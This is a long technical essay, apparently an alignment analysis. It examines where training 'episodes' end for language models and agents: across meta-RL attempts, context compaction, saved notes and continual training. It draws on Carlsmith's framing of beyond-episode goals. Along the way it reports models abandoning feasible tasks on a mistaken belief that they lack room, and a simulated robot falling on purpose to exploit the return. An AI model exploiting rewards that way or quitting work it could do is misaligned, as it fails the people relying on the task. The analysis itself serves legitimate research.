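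DeepSeek's engineers used a procedure that covers a slightly longer stretch of training. When the loss suddenly jumped, their software returned the model to an earlier state and changed part of the training method for a while. This discards some updates because of what happened after them, much as developers in Carlsmith's StarCraft example select agents by their final game. The procedure seems to create very weak pressure towards long-range goals, because it acts only when the loss spikes and discards a short stretch of training as a whole, whereas a single ordinary update to the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model can draw on 75 million tokens.

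### How reinforcement learning adds an episode

Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good responses to prompts. DeepSeek-V3's developers isolated packed examples from one another during this stage, but not during pretraining. The objective in fine-tuning is still to predict text that someone or something else has already written.

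In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model picks a token and the software appends it to the text that the model reads next. In the standard setup that Yang and colleagues describe, the state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. Each choice can therefore affect the rest of the response, unlike an output in pretraining, and the reward at the end depends on the whole response.

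The end-of-sequence token changes its role too. In pretraining it is a forecast that a document is over. In reinforcement learning it is an action that ends the episode, though chat models may use a separate marker for the end of a turn. Suppose that 10 percent of documents end at a certain kind of point. Pretraining pushes the probability of the token there towards 0.1. Now suppose that stopping at that point always earns a reward of 1, while continuing earns 0.7 on average because the model sometimes spoils a correct answer. If p is the probability of stopping, the expected reward is

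p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.7 = 0.7 + 0.3p

which is highest when p is 1. Training pushes the probability towards certainty, using weights that pretraining had set to match how often documents end.

The network need not represent this as the end of a scored unit, as long as it makes the token likely when stopping pays.

A response's score can also depend on other responses. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a common method, GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the responses get credits of 1, −1, −1 and 1. If all four earn 1, each gets a credit of 0. The size and direction of the update from one response therefore depend on other responses that the network could not read while writing it.

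By the time reinforcement learning begins, the network already has most of its abilities. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in pretraining and nearly another trillion of further text before its main reinforcement learning, which used over 100 million sampled attempts at tasks. What the network had learned about endings before then came from text, including stories, games and conversations that end for reasons unrelated to training. Reinforcement learning can adapt the features it learned from these endings to the end of a response, but the end of a response need not be the end of anything else. In a chat, the user replies, and the network then processes its finished response as the middle of a longer conversation. Designers can also credit a response with rewards from much later in an agent's work, after the software has cleared the response from the context window.

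## What becomes of the boundary when one context holds many attempts?

The argument that later rewards average to zero assumed that an agent carries no memory between runs. Some designers deliberately break that assumption by letting an agent attempt the same task several times with its earlier attempts in context, and by giving its early moves credit for later success. The network can then detect from its context where each attempt ends, but the training incentive continues past that point.

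### Learning while the weights stay fixed

These methods depend on in-context learning, in which a network's behaviour adapts to its input while its weights stay fixed. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", a language model can continue with "slow". The examples affect the prediction by changing the network's activations. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) describe this as an inner loop that runs whenever the network processes a prompt. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights over many tasks so that the inner loop works well.

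*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent built on this principle. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) calls it the first landmark among methods that learn through memory. In *RL²*, a trial is a series of episodes in the same environment. In one task, a trial is several runs through the same maze with the target in the same place, so the agent does best to explore during the first run and go straight to the target in the second.

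As in the LSTM version of PPO, the network has a memory called its hidden state. Here the hidden state persists between episodes, and the software clears it only at the end of a trial, before the agent enters a different maze. The return also covers the whole trial, so finding the target in the first episode earns credit for the time saved in the second.

At every step the network receives the new state, its last action, the reward and the termination flag. In the basic PPO program only the training software used that flag, but here the network needs it to interpret its memory of earlier steps. Suppose the agent reaches the target and is returned to the start. Without the flag, its last move would seem to have carried it across the maze.

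Duan and colleagues also tried building a boundary into the network's memory by resetting part of the hidden state at the end of each episode, and found no improvement in these tasks.

The network receives no such signal for the end of the trial, where credit stops, but it has a reason to track how much of the trial remains, because information gathered on the last step is useless. Duan and colleagues tested the trade-off between exploring and using what is already known on randomly generated decision problems. With 10 episodes per trial, their agent collected a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best human-designed algorithm. With 100 episodes, it fell behind, collecting 1,913.7 compared with 1,973.9. They attribute the advantage in short trials to the agent's switching sooner to using what it knows. A network could do this by tracking the time remaining or simply by exploring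 less and less at a rate that suits short trials, and the rewards alone can't show which.

### Credit for an attempt that fails

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with a language model, using a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at a task. If an attempt fails, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next, then starts again from the same initial state. The earlier attempts and reflections stay in its context. Training credits each reflection with the reward from the next attempt.

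A move in the first attempt gets the credit

G = g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃

where g₁ is the return from that move to the end of the first attempt, and g₂ and g₃ are the returns from the second and third. The symbol δ stands for the cross-episode discount, which is 0.6 by default. It applies once for each boundary between attempts, separately from the discount within an attempt.

Suppose the agent spends its first attempt exploring and earns 0, then uses what it found to succeed in the second attempt and earns 1. The trial ends there. The exploratory moves get a credit of 0 if δ is 0, and 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if δ is 0.6.

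Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on the alternative. Suppose the agent has two attempts and, instead of exploring, can guess on each with a 30 percent chance of success. Guessing is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × δ × 0.3, because the second guess happens only if the first fails. When δ is 0.6, guessing is worth 0.426, less than the 0.6 from exploring. When δ is 0, guessing is worth 0.3 and exploring is worth nothing. Exploring is the better choice when δ is above about 0.38.

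Even with δ at 0, training can teach the agent to use what it finds in its context, because moves in the second attempt still get credit for success in that attempt. But training can't reward the agent for gathering that information earlier.

In Carlsmith's terms, each attempt is an intuitive episode, and the incentivized episode covers all three attempts. An agent that gives up the first attempt to win the second is therefore doing what training rewards, much like the StarCraft agents that sacrifice early games, rather than showing a beyond-episode goal. The boundary between attempts is partial, as in White's taxi task, because credit that crosses it is discounted to 60 percent of its value.

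Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in this way and compared the results with those of ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. They used Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper, and Webshop (a simulated shopping site). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one and three attempts by their method and by the strongest of the ordinary methods.

| Task | Ordinary, one attempt | LaMer, one attempt | Ordinary, three attempts | LaMer, three attempts |
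|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

With three attempts, LaMer gains about 12 percentage points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. On the first attempt, it does worse on MineSweeper and Webshop, where some information is hidden and exploring could help, but no worse on Sokoban, where the agent can see the whole board. This pattern suggests that the agent gives up some early success to gain information. However, both methods used the same total number of attempts in training, so LaMer had fewer first attempts to learn from, which could also explain part of the drop.

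Intermediate discount values such as 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and Webshop, while MineSweeper benefited from a larger value such as 0.9. Performance also depended on what the agent carried across the episode boundary. On Sokoban, it solved 34.8 percent of tasks when its context kept only the earlier attempts and 56.4 percent when it kept only the reflections. Keeping only the reflections also worked best on Webshop and MineSweeper. *MAGE* (2026), a related method, likewise passes only reflections from one episode to the next.

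### A boundary announced in words

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method, ORBIT, which also puts three episodes in one context but has no separate reflection step and no discount between episodes. The reward is the number of episodes in which the agent succeeds, and every token in the sequence gets the same credit.

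ORBIT uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If four sequences on the same task contain 2, 1, 1 and 0 successes, each token in the sequence with two successes gets a credit of 1, even if it belongs to a failed first episode. When the first episode succeeds, tokens in the third also get credit for that success, which they could not have affected. As with other rewards that came before an action, this should mostly add noise.

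The software marks each boundary in the text with the words "New episode begins". According to the instructions, each episode resets the environment but keeps the same task, and the agent should use what it learned earlier.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Hangman and Blackjack, and tested it on two new ones. In a maze, it succeeded in 55 percent of third episodes, compared with 45 percent after ordinary single-episode training and 22 percent before either kind of training. In Mastermind, a code-breaking game, it succeeded in 59 percent of third episodes, whereas ordinary training lowered the rate from 27 to 21 percent. Since the games were new, the model can't have improved by remembering their solutions, and it seems to have learned something general about using earlier attempts.

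The evidence that the ORBIT agent learned to explore is weaker. After failing the first episode, it visited an average of 4.69 new states in the second, compared with 4.11 for the agent with ordinary training and 1.64 for the original model. Ordinary training therefore produced most of the increase without assigning credit across episodes.

What counts as an episode in this research depends partly on each paper's terminology. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) uses "meta-episode" for the span that Duan and colleagues call a trial.

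### When the task changes partway through

In all these methods, the task stays the same from one attempt to the next. A context can also contain unrelated tasks, as when a user asks for a summary and then for help with algebra. No software resets anything between the two tasks, and often nothing in the text marks the change.

Earlier tasks in a context can affect later answers. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave models a conversation of six turns on one task and then a question from another. After a history of summarization, accuracy on abstract algebra fell by about 23 percent for Mistral-7B and 8 percent for GPT-4, relative to a question with no history. But a history of judging film reviews raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on the same questions by 12 percent. When the final question was about a film review, most histories changed accuracy by no more than a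 few percent. These models are old, and the results show only that changing the task does not reliably remove the influence of earlier turns.

In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice a change of topic separately from whether they act on it. They joined unrelated conversations and asked ten models at each turn whether the user had changed the topic and which earlier turns were still relevant. After a change of topic, the correct answer to the second question is none.

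On a set of everyday conversations, GPT-4o-mini was good at noticing changes, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it listed old turns as relevant at every change. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses changes or reports ones that did not happen. On a set of factual questions, Phi-4, a small open model, almost never kept old turns, but its F1 score was only 0.37. The reasoning model o3 did well at both noticing changes and dropping old turns on the factual questions, but it kept old turns at 31 percent of changes in the everyday conversations. Models noticed a change more easily when a phrase signalled it. These results come from the models' answers to questions about the conversation, and a model's activations may depend on turns that it lists as irrelevant.

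Rød and colleagues measured the influence of old material more directly. They trained small transformers to predict the outputs of simple functions from examples, then tested them on prompts that switched from a linear function to a quadratic one. The more linear examples came first, the larger the error on the quadratic function. Each additional quadratic example reduced the error, but by less than the one before. The same happened when the quadratic examples came first. The old task's influence therefore faded gradually, though the training prompts had never switched between functions.

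Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, did train networks on such switches. Each sequence had 30 examples, and the function changed at a random point between the 10th and the 20th. Without being given the location of the change, the best possible predictor considers every candidate and computes

prediction = Σₖ αₖmₖ

where mₖ is the prediction based only on examples after candidate point k, and αₖ is the probability that the change happened there, given the examples so far. If two equally likely candidates give predictions of 4 and 1, the result is 2.5. If later examples raise the probability of the first candidate to 0.95, the result becomes 3.85. The trained network closely matched this predictor. It did not switch tasks at a single point, although with enough evidence the probabilities can concentrate on one candidate and produce nearly the same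 behaviour as a sharp switch.

The clearest case of a sharp boundary came when the input specified the exact change point in advance, and the network matched a predictor that uses only examples from the current function. Dudley and colleagues also trained a network on sequences in which the second function was nearly the negative of the first. This network was also given the exact change point, but it used the earlier examples because they were still informative.

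A network can therefore use a boundary to determine how to interpret old information rather than to discard it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) similarly argues that the type of change determines which of an agent's past experiences remain valid. For instance, if the coins in a maze become worthless, the agent's knowledge of the walls is still useful. When a task drifts steadily, there may be no boundary to find. *Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) shows that a variant of attention can learn to give recent examples more weight in such cases.

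### What the activations contain

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model often compresses the examples in a prompt into a single vector, a list of numbers among its activations that represents the current task. Researchers can obtain a task vector for finding opposites by averaging the activations at the arrows in many prompts like "hot → cold", as *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes. They then insert the vector while the model processes a new word without any examples. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts this as a success if the model does nearly as well as it does with examples, and better than it does with neither examples nor vector.

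A task vector can take values between those of two tasks, so it marks a boundary less clearly than it would if it jumped from one value to another when the task changed. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that mixed examples of several tasks in random order. In Llama-3 8B, the task vector for a mixture of two tasks lay roughly on the line between the vectors for each task alone, at a position that depended on the proportion of examples from each task. This fits a conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) that a task vector is a weighted sum of the preceding examples.

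Xiong and colleagues trained a small network to copy one character from a string of eight. Within each training prompt, every example copied the same position. When they tested the network on prompts in which half the examples copied the second character and half the sixth, it gave each answer a probability of about 0.5, although training had never rewarded such a mixture.

Blending task vectors by hand also produced mixed answers in Llama-3 8B, but with more irrelevant outputs than a mixed prompt did, so the vectors are only part of the explanation. Although the representation can be a graded mixture of tasks, the model tends to continue with a single task once it has produced the first token of an answer.

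In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on sequences that jumped between several series of numbers, with a label at the start of each segment to identify the series. When an earlier series resumes after one of these boundaries, the network can predict its first value only by using the label. After that, the numbers themselves reveal which series it is. They removed connections from the network to find which ones each prediction needed, and found that the first and second values relied on completely separate circuits.

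This network did contain a mechanism for starting a segment. The mechanism was useful in training because the label carried information that the network could not get elsewhere. A reset between the coin agent's runs provides no comparable information.

### Task boundaries and training boundaries

Daniels and colleagues describe the start of a segment as initiating "a new episode" of a task. This changes what the network reads but does not end the training episode. A training boundary depends on how far credit reaches, and losses in later segments still shape the network's computation in earlier ones, just as they do across the change points in Dudley and colleagues' sequences.

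Training boundaries also occur without a change of task. In ordinary GRPO, for example, each response to the same question is a separate episode. In LaMer and ORBIT, an attempt ends, but the task and the credit assignment both continue into the next attempt.

A probe could probably detect the start of a new episode in ORBIT's activations, since the announcement is in the text and the agent benefits from using it. But this would not locate the end of the incentivized episode, which comes after the last attempt, when the network has no more input to process.

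A better test would compare two agents that get the same announcements, one trained with a cross-episode discount of 0 and the other with 0.6. If both processed identical text, any difference in their activations at the announcement would have to come from training. Jiang and colleagues trained agents with different discounts, but compared their success rates rather than their activations. Even a clear difference in activations would be hard to interpret, because the agent with the higher discount has also learned to explore more, and the probe might detect only the tendency to explore.

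## What becomes of the boundary when an agent keeps notes or memory?

A coding agent can work for a day and process millions of tokens, far more than fit in its context window, the amount of text a language model can read at one time. The software around the model therefore clears the context partway through and passes on a summary or notes. The training methods that developers have described still assign credit for the final result to what the agent wrote before the context was cleared.

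### How a scaffold keeps a task going

A scaffold is the software that feeds a model its inputs, runs its tools and stores its notes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model some text, and the model outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a command that lists files. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything again, so each request repeats the contents of all the earlier ones. Servers reuse some stored calculations to save time, but the network needs only what the scaffold sends in the current request.

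The text grows until it approaches the limit of the context window. Performance can suffer sooner, because models recall information less accurately as the context gets longer. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) calls this effect context rot. Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI have built scaffolds that shorten the context during a task. In compaction, a summary replaces the earlier text and the agent continues from there. Anthropic distinguishes this from a context reset, in which the scaffold empties the window and starts a fresh agent with a handoff file describing the state of the work and the next steps.

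Either way, the agent's work falls into context segments, the stretches between one clearing and the next.

### A run with two segments

In CORAL, a method from Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, the agent itself decides when to clear its context. It has one tool for saving notes, which hold its plan and the facts it has confirmed, and another for clearing everything else. After a clearing, the next segment starts from

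(s, q, m)

where s is the system prompt (the standing instructions), q is the question and m is the saved notes. Zhu and colleagues call each segment an "episode".

In a simplified example, an agent has to find two numbers, X and Y, on the web and add them. In the first segment, the agent writes a plan, searches for X, finds that it is 42, saves "X = 42" and clears its context. In the second, it reads its notes, finds that Y is 58 and answers 100. The table follows the text of the first segment.

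| Text in the first segment | After the clearing | Credit for the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and question | Kept | No, the agent did not write it |
| Plan saved in the notes | Kept | Yes |
| Reasoning and search queries | Erased | Yes |
| Search results | Erased | No, the agent did not write them |
| The note "X = 42" | Kept | Yes |
| The call that clears the context | Erased, except for a description of the next step | Yes |

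The run receives a reward of 1 if its format is valid and its final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. Training copies this reward to every segment, so the search query that found X gets credit for an answer the agent produced after losing all record of the query.

The algorithm then rescales the rewards as GRPO does, but it calculates the average and standard deviation over segments rather than runs. Suppose this run succeeds and two other runs on the same question fail without clearing their contexts. The four segments have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so each segment of the successful run gets a credit of 1. If the agent had reached the same answer without clearing its context, the three segments would have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the successful one would get a credit of 1.41. Clearing the context therefore changes the size of the credit, but the segments before and after the clearing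 both still receive it.

The clearing does stop the gradient, much as a document mask does in pretraining. CORAL's training processes each segment separately, so the gradient for the answer "100" can't flow back into the activations that produced the note "X = 42". The second segment affects the training signal for the first only through the copied reward.

As with LaMer's attempts, the segment is only an intuitive episode, and the incentivized episode extends to the final answer.

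### How much the shared reward achieved

Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 103 research questions from the GAIA benchmark, eight times each. A plain agent with the same web tools answered 19.4 percent correctly. Adding CORAL's tools and instructions without any training raised this only to 20.4 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,173 example runs, most of them produced by Claude Sonnet 4, brought it to 41.6 percent, and reinforcement learning with the shared reward brought it to 42.8 percent.

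Only the last 1.2 points could come from credit that crosses segments, and they may be noise. The standard deviation across runs was 3.5 points before reinforcement learning and 1.9 points after. With eight runs before and eight after, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, which is larger than the gain. Reinforcement learning made the agent more consistent, and the lowest score among the eight runs rose from 36.9 to 39.8 percent.

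The shared reward also crossed few boundaries between segments. The trained agent cleared its context an average of 0.21 times per run on GAIA, so at least 79 percent of its runs had a single segment. It cleared its context about twice as often in failed runs as in successful ones. Zhu and colleagues think this is because a struggling agent accumulates more clutter, not because clearing causes failure.

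The supervised stage, which produced nearly all of the improvement, gave no credit across segments. Zhu and colleagues cut each example run at its clearings and trained the model to imitate each piece separately. The model learned to write notes like "X = 42" because Claude had written them at such points, whether or not they later proved useful. About 44 percent of the web research examples ended in a wrong answer. An agent can therefore learn to prepare for a later segment without any reward for the later result, so such preparation is weak evidence of which consequences training credited.

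### Credit across clearings in larger systems

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *CompactionRL* that the material crossing the boundary matters. They had the same model work on software problems and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The success rate ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 percent, a difference of 13 problems in 200.

Their training method also gives the final reward to every segment, including the summaries, but Li and colleagues object to giving it at full strength. If the reward appears at the end of each segment, the algorithm treats the outcome as though it arrived as soon as that segment finished. They correct for this with

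Â = (γλ)ᴺ A

where A is the credit calculated within the segment and N is the number of tokens the agent generates in later segments. The symbol λ is a second number between 0 and 1, which PPO uses to limit how far back credit spreads. If γλ is 0.9999 and the agent generates another 5,000 tokens after the segment, the credit falls to about 61 percent. After another 20,000 tokens it falls to about 14 percent.

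Zhu and colleagues considered discounting earlier segments but decided against it. They argue that a CORAL agent clears its context after finishing some groundwork, so a discount would discourage that groundwork. They admit that equal credit also rewards useless detours in a successful run. Both methods let credit cross the point where the context is cleared, but they differ on how much.

Li and colleagues' method became part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* had described GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max as the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". The model compacts its history whenever it nears the limit of its context window, and repeats this until the task is done, sometimes for more than 24 hours. The announcement doesn't give a formula for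 assigning credit.

In *Training Composer for longer horizons* (March 2026), Cassano and Rush of Cursor, which makes coding software, explain that they use the final reward for every token the model produces in a chain of context windows. A good result reinforces the summaries along with the work, and a summary that loses critical information becomes less likely. Compared with a carefully written summarization prompt, this training halved the errors due to compaction and used a fifth as many tokens. *MEMENTO* (2026), a method for agents that take notes on long material, also assigns every token the credit for the whole run.

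In one of Cursor's examples, an early version of Composer spent 170 turns getting the video game Doom to run on an unusual simulated processor. It reduced more than 100,000 tokens to a summary of about 1,000, with a list of remaining problems for "the next assistant", which had the same weights. The phrase might reflect some representation of a handover, or it might just be the usual wording of such documents. The reward depends only on whether the game eventually runs, so it doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

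### Behaviour near the end of a context window

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a tendency known as context anxiety. Compaction didn't stop this, so Anthropic's engineers used full context resets. The behaviour had largely gone in the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, and they dropped the resets.

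In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured the tendency with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which each extra disk doubles the number of moves. The models gave up on some problems, writing that the solution would take too many tokens, even though all the problems fitted well within their limits. Such refusals made up 73.4 percent of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3 percent for DeepSeek R1, but only 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

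Models were asked afterwards how many tokens their answers had needed. They overestimated by about 24 percent when they had expressed this worry and underestimated by 19 percent when they had not. Fine-tuning on successful solutions that never mentioned running out of room cut context anxiety by more than half. The limit these models responded to was therefore partly a mistaken estimate, which could change while the real context window stayed the same.

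In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a scaffold that displays how full the context is and warns the model when little space remains. The model can respond by replacing part of its history with a summary. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly did so after the first warning and then kept working. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and gave its answer. Across all the tests, it summarized part of its history in only 4 percent of tasks, compared with 42 to 53 percent for the others.

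Performance can depend heavily on whether the model or the scaffold manages the context. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56 percent of questions about US government finances when it managed its own context, but 21 percent when the scaffold compacted the context automatically.

The instructions also affected when models compacted. The scaffold normally told them not to consider it until the context was 85 percent full. Without that instruction and with a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first compacted when the context was 29 percent full instead of 84, and Opus 5.5, which had almost never compacted before, did so at 16 percent. Devoto and colleagues suggest that Kimi's training, which penalized overly long runs, may have taught it to save tokens even when it had plenty of space.

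This is the closest agents come to responding to an approaching boundary. A probe for remaining space might well succeed, especially when the scaffold includes that number in the input. But the probe would track the end of the context window, and an agent that can compact its context does not have to stop there. The same warning led some models to finish and others to continue, so even a perfect estimate of the remaining space would not show where the task or its reward ends.

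### State outside the network

Suppose a researcher records the activations during the first segment of the run that looks for X and Y. After the agent clears its context, the scaffold can start a second segment from the notes, or someone can shut the scaffold down and delete the notes. The recorded activations are the same in both cases. They may contain a prediction that the work will continue, but the scaffold determines whether it does.

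The notes also control what a later segment does. Zhu and colleagues altered entries in the notes at different points in successful runs. When they changed a plan immediately after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the altered plan. When they changed a fact several steps after the agent had confirmed it, the agent often noticed, because the original search results were still in its context. When they changed a fact saved before a clearing, the agent never recovered. These were informal tests without error rates, but the last result makes sense. If someone changes "X = 42" to "X = 43", the second segment has nothing to check the value against, so the agent will answer 101.

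Part of the agent's state, which can include its aims as well as its facts, is therefore in a file. If the notes list ten steps, the network may need to represent only the current one during each segment. A probe for the agent's horizon could then find nothing beyond a step such as "look up Y", even though the ten steps lead to an outcome many segments away. To see how far the activity extends, a researcher would have to examine the notes, the scaffold's rules for restarting the agent, and how the network responds when it rereads the notes.

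Notes in plain language are easier to inspect than activations, but not all stored state is readable. Bolin explains that Codex's compaction now returns an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Users can't read this item as a summary.

Text cleared at a boundary can also enter the network again long afterward. Devoto and colleagues' scaffold archives whatever the model compacts, and GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved archived material after 19 percent of its compactions. A Codex user's forum post, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, describes a similar optional mode in which the agent can open a new window and still look up its older history.

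If the coin agent kept a notebook that survived the resets, its average would no longer be zero, just as when memory carries over between runs. This would be true even if the network started every run blank.

### "Episode" in memory systems

Some scaffolds store records of conversations for months, and their designers use "episode" in a third sense. *HiMem* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines an episode as a stretch of dialogue about one topic. A language model reads the conversation and marks a boundary wherever the topic changes or the speaker's intent or emotional state shifts abruptly. The system saves each episode with a timestamp and a summary, and keeps separate notes on facts and the user's preferences.

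HiMem's stored episodes help it find old information. It scored 80.7 percent on questions about long, multi-session dialogues. Removing the episodes lowered the score to 69.3 percent, while removing the notes lowered it only to 79.6 percent.

The exact position of a boundary matters less in memory than in training. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) also divide conversations by theme in *EnSIMem*, and say that the division "need not recover one uniquely correct boundary" as long as it keeps related evidence together. A scored training episode needs an exact end, because moving it by one step can add or remove a reward.

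Neither system updates the model's weights as conversations accumulate, so everything that carries over from one session to the next is in the store.

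## What becomes of the boundary when training never stops?

When a system keeps updating its weights while people use it, the weights also carry information from one session to the next, and clearing the context doesn't erase it. Training that never ends puts no upper limit on the length of the incentivized episode, whereas the training run in Carlsmith's example limited it to six months.

Online training updates the weights on data as it arrives, rather than on a dataset fixed beforehand. Continual training keeps doing this for as long as the system is in use. Both can still use episodes. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) defines a robot's objective as a sum of rewards up to a final step, and *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an episodic or unending formulation depending on the problem.

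Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that episodes are at odds with continual learning. To estimate an expected return, researchers have to run the same situation many times, but nobody can reset the real world to do so. They also drop the division between training and testing, treating all past experience as training and all future experience as testing. They propose judging an agent by how much better another policy would have done over some number of steps from each situation the agent reached. A new evaluation window starts at every step, so the windows overlap and none of them marks the end of an episode.

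### What replaces the episodic return

If the coin agent's maze never resets, the return has no final term. One way to keep the total finite is to discount with γ below 1. Another approach is to maximize the average reward per step over an ever longer stretch:

r = lim (1/h) E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₕ] as h → ∞

Suppose the agent can take 5 coins now or open a door that adds 0.1 coins per move forever. With γ at 0.9, the door is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 coin, so the agent should take the 5. With γ at 0.99, the door is worth 10 coins. Under average reward, the 5 coins add nothing because a single gain averaged over endless moves comes to zero, while the door raises the average by 0.1. Kazemi and Perez (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, consider average reward more appropriate for an agent with one uninterrupted lifetime.

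With discounting, the horizon fades out gradually, so anyone who wanted to say where the incentivized episode ends would have to pick a cut-off.

In practice, a value estimate stands in for the rest of the endless sum. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested a version with the target

y = r − r̄ + γV(s′)

where r̄ is a running estimate of the average reward. Subtracting it makes the values easier to learn without changing which moves are best. The termination flag has gone from the formula.

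Agents are still hard to train over long horizons. When Wan and colleagues raised the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 without subtracting the average reward r̄, SAC, a common algorithm for robot control, lost about 68 percent of its advantage over random moves on a simulated humanoid. Engineers who train without episodes therefore have a practical reason to keep discounting future rewards.

### Robots that fall on purpose

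Designers can remove the boundary from the return while keeping the reset in the simulator. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) did this with Hopper, a one-legged robot, in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*. The simulator still stood Hopper up after each fall, but the return continued through the reset as if it were an ordinary step.

Hopper then learned to dive forward, fall over and start again, because diving is faster than hopping and a fall no longer cut off later rewards. In most runs its average reward was higher than after episodic training, but it collected less than 1,000 between resets, about what it would get by standing still. It performed as well as the episodic version only after Farrahi and Mahmood added a penalty of 500 for each fall to the reward.

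Wan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more directly, using tasks that differed only in whether the return stopped at a reset. Each reset carried a 10-point penalty. Over 10,000 steps, a humanoid trained by SAC with a return that continued past resets fell and reset 163.5 times on average, and earned 8.01 points per step. With the episodic return, it reset 1.4 times and earned 6.16. The simulator was the same in both cases, so changing how the training software calculated the return was enough to cause the difference in falls.

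The earlier result that rewards after a complete reset average to zero doesn't cover these robots, because their actions determine when the reset happens. In a further comparison, raising the penalty for a reset from 1 to 100 cut the humanoid's resets from 215.3 to 2.2, while its reward excluding that penalty barely changed.

Removing resets causes a different problem. Farrahi and Mahmood trained a simulated arm to reach for targets, and without regular resets it often stayed still or got stuck against its joint limit. Resets had been helping the arm explore, whether or not they ended an episode.

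### Weights as a memory

Suppose the coin agent keeps training while in use, in mazes where the coins are usually behind blue doors. The updates make it more likely to choose blue doors. Even if its next run starts with a blank context and no notes, it will still favor them.

Updating a language model's weights during use is called test-time training. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on the subject and describes it as growing fast. Some methods add a periodic "sleep" phase that transfers what the model has learned in context into its weights. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) trains a policy to manage these weight updates, including skills that it stores as weights and reuses across a stream of queries.

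In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) update an agent several times within a single task, using the text of its own run. Each update changes the agent that writes the next stretch of text, which is then used in a later update. This helps when the text contains something new, but an agent that is stuck trains on its own repetitions and drifts further. They therefore give less weight to repeated phrases. Their method raised success rates by up to 5.0 percentage points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 4.9 points on a set of software problems. They think the method mostly preserves abilities the agent already had.

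A model can also adapt through its context and weights together. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), adding past experience to the context gave the largest gain of any single method, and combining it with weight updates by GRPO gave the largest gain overall. The accumulated state there persists across the whole stream of tasks.

An update doesn't guarantee a lasting memory, though. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) points out that a model may predict nearby text better after an update and still be unable to use the information later. The paper proposes testing recall after removing the original context, so that the test measures what the weights retain, not what the model can reread.

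Training can carry information from one task to the next through the weights without rewarding the agent's behavior in the first task for its effect on the second. Wang and colleagues' updates, for example, train on text that the agent has already produced, and nothing in the loss rewards the agent for writing text that will make a later update more useful.

### A coding model that trains on its users

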